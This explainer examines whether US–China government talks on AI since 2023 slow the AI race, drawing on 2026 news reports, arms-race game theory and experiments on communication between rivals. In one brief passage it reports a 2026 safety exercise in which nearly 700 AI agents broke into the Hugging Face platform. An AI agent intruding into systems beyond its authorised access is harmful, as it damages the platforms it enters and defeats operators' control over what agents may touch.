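# Effects of US–China dialogue on artificial intelligence on the AI race

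## What the talks are and what counts as racing

The governments of the United States and China have held talks on artificial intelligence (AI) since November 2023, while companies and state bodies in both countries compete to build the most capable systems. As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, a direct line for communicating about serious AI incidents. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to these in Washington on 24 September, at a summit where Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The channel was not yet operating in mid-November, according to *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), a report by the US government-funded broadcaster Voice of America, and communication still ran mostly through direct contact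 between senior officials. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the American side, told a television interviewer that the United States "must stay ahead" of China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Officials had scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, to be led by Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

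The official texts use two names for the same technology. The Trump administration calls it "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House announced in September that both sides had agreed at the summit to use that term. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the summit still uses "AI".

### The terms

Racing means speeding up AI development, or accepting more risk in it, because a rival might get ahead. Trump has resisted calls to slow down on the ground that a slowdown would help China catch up, which is a clear case of racing (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). Moving fast without that motive is not racing. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that development matters more than anything else, and rejected American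 laboratory chiefs' calls for a slower pace. A Chinese programme that moves fast for that reason alone is not racing, and talks with Washington would give it little reason to change. A California laboratory that rushes out a model to beat another California laboratory is racing, but the talks would give it little reason to change either, because its rival takes no part in them.

Official dialogue, which diplomats call Track I, is between the two governments. On 20 September 2026 Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York to prepare the Washington summit, and the American side proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Expert dialogue is between people who hold no office (Track II), or between such people and officials acting in a private capacity (Track 1.5). When Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster,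 set out possible topics for November, it drew on conversations with central participants in the US–China Track II talks and with people connected to the Chinese negotiators.

Threat perception is one side's belief about what the other can do with AI and what it intends to do. Beliefs about capability and intent can change separately. In his 20 November interview, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported at greater length, Bessent judged that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, which is a belief about capability. He also called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and linked them to cyberattacks, which is closer to a belief about intent. Other Americans see the gap differently. VOA reported after the September summit that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security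 Council official, thinks the United States has an advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making equipment or remote computing to foreign buyers. The H200 is the most capable Nvidia processor that Chinese companies may buy, and the seller needs a licence. The rule of 16 November covers sales as well as chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power.

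These limits exist because AI is dual-use, serving both civilian and military purposes. Bessent describes America's commercial laboratories as "our shield" against foreign AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, says that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make military decisions faster than its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Officials cannot easily tell whether a rented chip will be used for civilian or military purposes.

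A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Chip controls fit this pattern fairly well. American officials restrict chips to protect a lead that they regard as defensive. Chinese companies order few H200s and work on their own chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule. Trump described part of this loop at a press briefing on 20 November, saying that if American companies do not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

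The incident channel is a confidence-building measure, a step such as notification or exchange of information that reduces misreading without limiting arms. An example that the researcher Christopher LaRoche gave in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and which The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* repeated, shows why it could help. If AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision, accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The scenario is plausible, since earlier in 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The September agreement also covered faster work on military crisis communications, an older measure of the same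 kind, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported.

### The official contacts

- November 2023, Woodside, California: Joe Biden and Xi Jinping
- May 2024, Geneva: officials of the two governments
- November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi
- May 2026, Beijing: Donald Trump and Xi
- 24 September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi

Five of the six talks were meetings between presidents, where AI was one of several subjects. The Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the leaders also had trade, drugs and Taiwan to discuss. The other, in Geneva, was about AI alone, although 聯合新聞網 calls the September 2026 session the "first" AI dialogue between the two countries.

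The Lima and Beijing meetings were eighteen months apart. Comparing how hard the two countries raced during and after that gap, treating it as a period without talks, gives only loose evidence of the talks' effect, because the American presidency changed hands and AI systems improved a great deal during the gap.

### Three routes from talk to racing

Talks could affect racing by changing what each side believes about its rival, how much it invests, or how it behaves towards that rival. These effects are often connected, since a government that fears its rival less has less reason to spend, but each needs separate evidence.

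**Beliefs.** Bessent has mostly described the talks as a way for the two countries to understand each other better. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in September he spoke of "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, and that in November he told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Former American officials make a more self-interested case. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, set out their view that talks offer Washington insight into Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

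If the talks affected beliefs, someone's judgment would shift after a session, and that person could trace the shift to something learned there. It would be good evidence, for example, if Chinese officials explained how their laboratories test models before release, and a later American assessment cited the explanation and rated a reckless Chinese release as less likely. Surveys that put the same question to similar people before and after a round would also help. A friendly sentence at a press conference would be much weaker evidence, because the speaker gives up nothing by saying it. Theorists call this cheap talk, in contrast to a costly signal, which is an act that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating. The talks could also have a harmful effect. If a session revealed that the rival was closer than expected, fear might rise and increase racing.

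**Investment.** This covers whether the talks lead governments and companies to put less money, computing power and staff into AI than they otherwise would, or to move some of it from building systems to testing them. Early signs from the American side suggest no change. Trump announced at a briefing that he and Xi would make "joint guardrails" for AI, but didn't say what they would contain. At the same briefing, he promised to keep pushing for new data centres and threatened penalties for companies that build them abroad.

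Showing an effect would require a budget or construction plan that departs from the path announced before the talks, and evidence from a document or decision-maker that the rival's conduct was the reason. A fall in spending alone would not be enough. If American, Chinese and European companies all trimmed their plans in the same quarter, a shortage of electricity or paying customers would be a more likely cause. Chinese chip purchases could provide more specific evidence. Bessent attributes the small number of H200 orders to Chinese efforts to build a domestic supply of chips. If Chinese buyers returned to American chips and spent less on replacing them, with no change in the licence terms, that would suggest some trust that the supply will last.

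**Competitive behaviour** covers what each side does to hold the other back and how much risk it accepts to stay ahead. It includes export controls, the timing of model releases, the amount of testing before them, and the recruitment of allies. In November, the United States talked and competed with China in the same week. On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including joint work against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. When asked about it, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings.

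The relevant observations are acts, such as a government withdrawing or softening a control, a laboratory holding back a release for more testing because its foreign rival had promised the same, or one government warning the other through the incident channel before the press had the story. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for passing the news on. If either government adopted such a rule and gave the channel as its reason, that would be an early and fairly convincing sign that the talks were having an effect. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued for a larger step, in which the two governments would discuss what developers must do before they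 release a system.

Talks may well achieve something valuable without following any of these routes. A channel that stops an accident from becoming a military crisis would be worth setting up even if both countries kept building at the same pace. Bessent said that the understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, expects discussions of risk to continue but thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Success at preventing accidents should therefore not count as evidence of less racing.

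### The counterfactual problem

The effect of a talk is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, but only what happened is on record. This makes the chip rule of 16 November 2026 hard to interpret. It came almost eight weeks after the Washington summit and three days before Shenzhen, and that timing might suggest that the talks did nothing to restrain the United States.

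Without the September summit, the rule might have come in October, or it might have been harsher, since the published version still allowed licensed sales of the H200. Officials may also have issued the rule earlier because the Shenzhen meeting was approaching, if they wanted it in force before the presidents met and a delay became awkward. The dates are equally consistent with each of these possibilities.

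Domestic politics offers a rival explanation that has little to do with the talks. In the weeks before the rule, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left his post after confirming a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent whom the US government is investigating over possible chip smuggling, and Bessent criticised the Commerce Department for failing to blacklist a company tied to her. The Treasury, whose secretary leads the dialogue with China, and the National Security Council then directed and wrote the Commerce Department's rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that officials in Beijing attribute the latest curbs to divisions inside the administration.

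Another complication in using this rule as a test is that American officials had kept chip controls out of the September AI talks, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The rule therefore broke no promise made in those talks. At most, it bears on the more general hope that talking about one part of the rivalry will ease the rest.

The state of the race may also affect whether talks happen. Chan suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve discussions with China. If so, a calm period after a summit could result from the same confidence that made the summit possible, and the summit itself might have had no effect.

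Evidence about how officials made decisions can narrow the possibilities. Dated drafts would show whether officials had begun the chip rule before September, and whether anyone removed a clause or postponed publication for the sake of a meeting. Testimony from the people involved would also help, though people who run talks tend to credit them with results. Historians usually get these records long after the event, and those for 2026 are mostly missing.

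Chinese restraint is also hard to attribute to the AI dialogue. China has extended its suspension of some restrictions on rare-earth exports to the United States until January, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The dialogue could have contributed, but a wish to preserve the two countries' trade truce, which began in October 2025 and expires on 10 January 2027, would explain the extension just as well.

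## When theory says talk between rivals slows an arms race

Few records of how officials made their decisions in 2026 are public, but game theorists have long studied the general problem of whether talking can change what two rivals do when each fears that the other will arm. Their answers depend heavily on what the rivals talk about and how much each stands to lose.

Cheap talk is hard to believe, because a government that plans to race can promise restraint as easily as one that means it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the usual way to model cheap talk. Each player learns its own private circumstances, all players send messages at the same time, and then they act. The messages don't directly change anyone's gains or losses, so they matter only if the listener has some reason to believe them.

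Trump's promise of "joint guardrails" for AI was cheap talk in this sense. Such statements can stop an arms race under some conditions.

### How a little fear spreads

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, modelled two states that must each decide whether to build new weapons without seeing the other's choice. Building costs c. A state that builds alone gains an advantage worth m, and a state that holds back while its rival builds loses d. If both hold back, each gets 0. With illustrative values of c = 3, m = 1 and d = 5, one state's results look like this:

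| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −c = −3 | m − c = −2 |
| **Hold back** | −d = −5 | 0 |

This state likes mutual restraint best and being outpaced least. If it were sure whether its rival would build, it would do the same. When it is unsure, its choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to its rival building. Its expected payoff is (1 − p)m − c from building and −pd from holding back, so it builds if p exceeds (c − m)/(d − m).

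Here the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Suppose the state starts out seeing a 0.6 chance that its rival will outpace it. Building then brings −2.6 on average and holding back brings −3, so it builds. If talks lower the feared chance to 0.4, building brings −2.4 and holding back brings −2, so it stops. The talks work even though the state still sees a 40 per cent chance that its rival will outpace it.

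If the loss from being outpaced, d, rises to 9, the threshold falls to 2/8, or 0.25, and the same talks fail. With a 0.4 chance that the rival builds, holding back has an expected payoff of −3.6, compared with −2.4 for building. Officials who believe that losing the AI race would be a national disaster are in roughly this position. Bessent's remark that the United States "must stay ahead" suggests a large d, though nobody can put a number on it.

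The cost of building also matters. Baliga and Sjöström note that a private benefit from arming has the same effect in the model as a lower cost. AI earns money and has many civilian uses, so its net cost to a government may be very low. If this cost, c, falls below m, the state builds even when it is certain that its rival will not. Game theorists call such a player a dominant strategy type, and no message from a rival will change its decision. If Gao Wen's view that development matters more than anything else guided Chinese policy, China would come close to this type.

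In the full model, the feared chance p, so far taken as given, comes from each state's ignorance of the other's costs, and a small fear can grow until a race is certain. For example, if a state's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 4, being outpaced costs 5, and building alone gains 0.2, then 5 per cent of possible rivals would build whatever the other side did. A 5 per cent chance of meeting such a rival is enough to make any state with a cost below 0.44 build in self-defence, which is 11 per cent of possible states. Each side can work this out, so the feared chance rises to 11 per cent and more states build. The share then rises to 18, 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 per cent. Both states then build for certain, although each thought it 95 per cent likely that the other would have preferred mutual restraint.

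How far fear spreads depends on how common low-cost states are. It reaches every possible state if, for every cost c, the share of possible states with a cost below c is at least c/d. If low-cost states are rare enough, it can stop partway. The spread also requires distrust on both sides. Baliga and Sjöström point out that fear could not spread this way if everyone knew one state's preferences for certain. Talks could therefore stop it by making one side's motives plain, without having to build mutual trust.

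### How words alone can stop the race

One obstacle to slowing an arms race through talk is that each state wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself, and so has a reason to send the most reassuring message available. If every state sends the same message, the listener learns nothing from it. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race would still follow with certainty even if the states more inclined to arm admitted it and the others professed peace.

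What does work is a less obvious arrangement with two messages, Dove and Hawk, and three groups of states. Very tough states have the lowest costs and include those that would build regardless. Normal states have the highest costs and want to avoid building. Fairly tough states lie between them and mainly want to match whatever their rival does. The very tough and the normal both say Dove, and the fairly tough say Hawk. The results are as follows:

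- After two Hawks, both states hold back, because each has learned that its rival is willing to match restraint.
- After one Hawk and one Dove, both build.
- After two Doves, normal states hold back and very tough states build.

No group gains by switching its message. Fairly tough states care most about matching what their rival does, and saying Hawk guarantees that they will. Normal states say Dove because most rivals are normal too, and saying Hawk would get them into races more often. Very tough states say Dove because they hope to arm against a rival that has held back.

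Exchanging messages helps because it identifies the fairly tough states. If both states send the message "Dove", each knows that its rival is either normal or very tough. If very tough states are rare, a normal state can then risk holding back, which breaks the chain of fear. In the model, talk that costs nothing can lower the probability of a race from 1 to almost 0.

Baliga and Sjöström show that any cheap talk that prevents an otherwise certain arms race will sometimes lead the normal states to trust a liar. They give the example of Hitler, who in 1935 accepted a naval accord that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, without intending to keep to it. A government that enters talks on these terms takes a risk that depends on how common such rivals are.

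The result is encouraging but fragile, because the same model also allows an outcome in which both sides ignore every message, and another in which mutual restraint follows only about half the time. We can't tell from the mathematics which of these outcomes real governments would reach. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, whereas the American chip rule of November 2026 came from an administration whose departments disagreed.

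Whether talk between rivals conveys information depends on the model's assumptions. In the basic version of *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), where only one side sends messages, cheap talk conveys none. If sending a message has slightly worse consequences for one kind of state than for another, it conveys some. Public promises at a summit may well have such consequences, since critics at home can quote them later. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) is more hopeful about cheap talk because its model gives threatened states more ways to respond, such as building arms, changing alliances or striking first. A hostile statement can provoke any of these responses, so a state has reason not to make one lightly, and adversaries' statements can therefore affect how others judge their intentions.

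The argument that talk slows an arms race assumes that most states would rather hold back if their rival did. If both would build even when the other held back, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and Baliga and Sjöström say that talking beforehand is then useless. Which game the United States and China are playing over AI is disputed.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that choose whether to pause or race towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Drawing on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states fear losing control of the technology enough, both pause without needing reassurance. If both fear it less than they fear defeat, both race, and this is most likely when they are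 nearly level. A leader may also pause while a laggard takes the opportunity to race. Trust and signals of intention settle the outcome only in the remaining case, where both states would prefer a joint pause but each fears being the only one to pause.

The paper's claim that a pause is becoming more likely deserves some caution, because it is a preprint without peer review and two of its seven authors list affiliations with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The sorting is still useful because it shows that reassurance alone would be enough only under narrow conditions. It also suggests that talks could do more than reassure. States act on the danger they perceive, so exchanging evidence about loss of control could move both governments into a situation where a pause looks sensible.

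### When knowing more raises the danger

In the models so far, learning about a rival mostly eases the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that learning about a rival's capabilities can instead lead competitors to accept more risk. Baliga and Sjöström, by contrast, model whether competitors build at all.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI avoids causing a disaster. Suppose one team has a capability of 1.2 and its rival 1.5. If both choose full safety, they score 0.2 and 0.5, and the stronger team wins. If the weaker team cuts its safety to 0.5, its score rises to 0.7 and it wins, but its AI has a 50 per cent chance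 of causing a disaster.

The teams show restraint because a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, while a rival's safe success is usually worth something. That value falls as enmity rises. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, but at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster and has little reason to be careful for the rival's sake.

Each team's capability is a random draw between 0 and some maximum, and a higher maximum means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

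| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability up to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, capability up to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability up to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams cannot tell whether they are ahead or behind, because a team that doesn't know whether cutting safety would change the result cuts less. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks and strong ones stay careful. A reckless team then wins only if every team is weak, which becomes unlikely as the range of capability widens.

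When everyone knows everything, danger comes from close contests, because a strong leader who sees a rival just behind will cut safety to stay in front. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more allows full safety. This is why openness is the least safe condition in the table's first row. At an enmity of 0.5, a given lead allows more safety, and in the last row openness is safer than private knowledge, though still less safe than ignorance.

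Armstrong and colleagues also found that less enmity always reduces the risk, and they suggested building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. A dialogue between governments might therefore reduce the risk by making the rivals less hostile, but it could also show them that they are closer than they thought, which might counteract that benefit.

An important weakness of the model is that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) removed this assumption by adding luck. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a lead affects the chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.2 in net performance wins 55 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 88 per cent at 10. The earlier model corresponds to infinite decisiveness.

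In this model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, the two are equally dangerous at a decisiveness of about 6, and public knowledge is safer below that. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a good deal and cutting corners on safety gains little even in a close race, so states that can see they are level restore their safety measures quickly. When capabilities are private, weak laggards go on taking risks for longer. As in the earlier model, having no information at all is at least as safe as private knowledge, though real states are unlikely to know so little about their own strength.

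Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans built quickly in response. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its real capabilities. Their example of the opposite danger is the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, which showed the Americans that they had a close rival and led them to hurry their own programme.

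The atomic bomb illustrates a change in decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. Spending rose steeply, and they later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared it might ignite the atmosphere. These cases make the mechanism easier to picture, but they were chosen as illustrations, and each has other possible explanations.

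In the basic version of the model, only the winner uses the technology, but the United States and China will both use their own AI systems whoever leads. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count too, both sides put less effort into safety, because part of the benefit of each side's caution goes to the other. Research budgets are also fixed in the model, so it cannot be used to predict whether talks would change spending.

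Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the AI race, and what governments believe about it may matter more than the truth. In 2023, some experts placed human-level AI decades away, a view that suggested low decisiveness and favoured openness. If officials now think that more computing power reliably produces a lead, they are likely to act as though decisiveness were high, which would make comparing capabilities in public riskier.

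### Reassurance through costly acts

When words are not enough to reassure a rival, a state can try a costly signal. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other this way if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. The paper applies this theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts at reassurance at the end of the Cold War.

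Whether a step builds trust depends on how much a state gives up by taking it. Suppose a rival's trust is worth 5 to a state that wants cooperation and 2 to a state with hostile aims. Both would give up 1 to win that trust, so the rival learns nothing from a step that small. Only the cooperative state would give up 3, so a step of that size reveals its aims. Neither state would give up 6. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, describe the argument that peaceful states should always be able to find a signal that is worthwhile for them but not for hostile states.

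AI may eliminate that range. If a hostile state expects to gain 8 from lulling its rival, it will take any step that a cooperative state would take, so the step doesn't show which kind of state it is. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, raise a similar problem about the United States, which might one day gain overwhelming power through AI. Penalties that look large today may seem trivial to a much stronger state, so an aggressive government could feign restraint until it had the advantage. Intentions also change, because new leaders take office and power may alter the people who hold it. China could believe the current American president completely and still worry about his successors.

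One remedy they consider is tying hands, which means making a promise more damaging for a leader to break, for instance by giving it publicly. They doubt this would be enough on its own, because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. They are more hopeful when China is unsure whether such overwhelming power is possible at all, or whether the United States would get it. Partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent the extreme response they worry about most, an attack meant to stop American AI development.

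By these standards, few American acts would count as strong signals. Withdrawing the chip rule of 16 November 2026 would have some value as a signal, because a government seeking dominance would lose part of its lead by doing so. But it would be ambiguous, since selling chips also earns money and, according to Trump, gives China less reason to make its own. Licensed sales of the H200 are a weaker signal because officials can refuse the next licence. A law that later presidents could not easily undo would do more to address the fear that American intentions will change.

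China would send a fairly strong signal by placing large new orders for American chips while spending less on domestic replacements. This would make its AI industry depend on American permission, which a state preparing for confrontation would want to avoid. Extending the suspension of rare-earth controls until January is a weak signal because China can easily reverse it. In November 2026 both countries were moving away from the stronger signals.

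The incident channel lets both governments send smaller signals. If one government used it to report a serious failure in one of its own systems before the other side found out, it would reveal a weakness that a hostile state would probably rather hide. Setting up the channel required little of either government, so it is much weaker evidence of their intentions than such a report would be.

### What the two sides should talk about

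In theory, talks are most likely to slow a race when they are about intentions and fear drives the race. They can make each side think the other is less likely to build, and even cheap talk can do this when determined aggressors are rare. Bessent's stated aim of preventing misunderstandings fits this case. Such talks will probably change little if either government would build at the same speed without a rival, or thinks defeat so terrible that it can't tolerate even a small chance of it.

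Sharing **safety methods** could make both sides safer, but it wouldn't give either a reason to slow down. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams skimp on safety because it slows them down, so a shared technique that gave the same protection with less delay would let both sides be safer at any given pace. Each country would also benefit from the other's greater care. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a pause is attractive because governments fear catastrophe, so a government that believed the danger was under control might even speed up. The added safety would still be worth the faster pace if the methods worked as well as both sides thought.

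According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technology before they have learned to limit its risks, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable leaves a risky technology unused until it catches up with the leader. Sharing safety methods with such a laggard would be most useful before it catches up.

Sharing information about capability levels has the least predictable effect. The models predict less corner-cutting if talks convince both governments that China is as far behind in chips as Bessent says, but more if talks show that the two are nearly level and both think a small lead would decide the race. The insight into Chinese advances that some former American officials value in the dialogue could therefore make the race either safer or more dangerous. Statements about capability are also hard to take at face value, as Khrushchev's boast showed.

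Governments could make such exchanges less risky by attaching them to a bargain. *The IAEA Solution*, whose title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides sometimes have enough reason to keep the pact without anyone enforcing it. When the rewards of leading are high, whether they do depends on how far ahead the leader is. Each side would also need a way to check that the other was complying, which is hardest when the technology has military uses.

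## Experiments and simulation games on communication between rivals

Experiments show what people actually do when someone else could exploit them, whereas game theory shows what rivals would do if they weighed probabilities and payoffs correctly. Experiments also avoid the counterfactual problem, because researchers can randomly choose who reads a message or who may talk, and then compare those people with the rest. This evidence is limited because most participants are students or members of the public, who have no say over chips, armies or AI budgets.

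No known experiment has tested how exposure to the real US–China dialogue on AI affects people's beliefs or choices. Existing studies cover parts of this question, mainly whether messages about the race change public opinion and whether rivals cooperate more when they can communicate.

### Messages about an AI arms race

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports the survey experiment closest to this subject, conducted in 2018. GovAI, an AI governance research group then based at Oxford University, published the report. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans and selected 2,000 of them to match the adult population in gender, age, race and education.

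All of them read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups read one further message:

- **Stay ahead of China.** Some American military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more. A leaked official memo compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.
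- **Risk of war.** The two countries may rush to deploy military AI that they don't fully understand, which could set off a rapid escalation involving cyber and nuclear weapons. Elon Musk warns that competition over AI is the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity.** The same warning about escalation, followed by the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be a catastrophe but that good management could make it a benefit to the world.

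Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if it had to give up some advantages. The remaining respondents in each group were neutral, didn't know or skipped the question.

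| Message | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (510 people) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Stay ahead of China (505) | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risk of war (493) | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity (492) | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war message had a clear effect, and only on support for investment. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), average support for investment fell from about 0.61 to 0.44. GovAI described this as a 27 per cent fall, which makes the change sound larger than it was. Support for cooperation hardly changed.

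Even this modest result is uncertain. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons. If no message had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would still produce at least one apparent effect about a quarter of the time. The common humanity message shared the war message's paragraph about escalation, yet it did not change support for investment. Hawking's more hopeful ending may have cancelled out the warning, or the effect of the war message may have been partly due to chance.

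Answers to the two statements, one on arming against China and one on cooperating with it, were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). Many Americans evidently saw no conflict between the two policies, so public support for talks could grow without weakening support for the race. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, GovAI's chapter on these results, reports that people who had read about the risk of war were more likely to treat the policies as alternatives. If that holds, a dialogue that publicised shared dangers would do more to reduce public support for racing than one that only showed the two governments getting along.

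These results predate current AI systems by years, and they also predate any official talks on the subject. In 2018, about as many Americans said their own country's AI research was the best in the world as said the same of China's. By 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that three times as many Americans considered China more advanced in AI as considered the United States more advanced. A message about staying ahead might have a different effect on people who believe their country is already behind.

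We found no newer survey experiment on the race itself. The closest is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including China and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge proposals whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. Respondents in both countries preferred rules run by governments to those run by companies. The experiment was about how to regulate AI, so it cannot show whether Chinese respondents would want less competition after hearing about talks, but it suggests that researchers could ask the Chinese public that question.

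GovAI also proposed testing how opinions change when people receive accurate information about each country's AI capabilities. Such information would be closer than a quotation from Musk to what a dialogue might provide.

### Talking in the laboratory

Psychologists and economists have studied communication for decades using social dilemmas, games in which each player earns more by acting selfishly but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if none do. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example. In theory, talking beforehand does not help players cooperate in that game, but in laboratory experiments it helps a great deal.

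*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 effect sizes from this research. On average, communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations, a very large effect by the standards of social psychology. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average player who could communicate would cooperate more than about 84 per cent of those who couldn't.

Balliet found that communication increased cooperation by 1.21 standard deviations when players talked face to face, but by 0.46 when they exchanged written messages. On the same bell curve, the average player who talked face to face was more cooperative than 89 per cent of silent players, compared with 68 per cent for the average player who wrote messages. If governments behaved similarly, a meeting between presidents would do more for cooperation than a written notice sent through the incident channel,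 though the notice might still be better at preventing an accident.

Balliet also found that communication helped more in larger groups. The US–China dialogue has only two parties, so the overall average effect may overstate how much communication would help, and results from students may not carry over to states.

A later and much larger meta-analysis, *Institutions and cooperation*, supports the main finding. It drew on six decades of research with about 230,000 participants and compared nine features of social dilemmas. Communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments for what players did) raised cooperation most. Cooperation was also higher where players' interests conflicted less. The AI dialogue has so far given the two governments a way to communicate, but no agreed penalty for breaking a promise.

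To judge whether talk would work between governments, it is important to know why it works so well in the laboratory. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, tested several explanations. People who talk may feel closer to each other, they may make promises that they don't like to break, or they may learn which partners are cooperative and cooperate only with those. Face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and roughly 74 per cent of that increase came from recognising cooperative partners.

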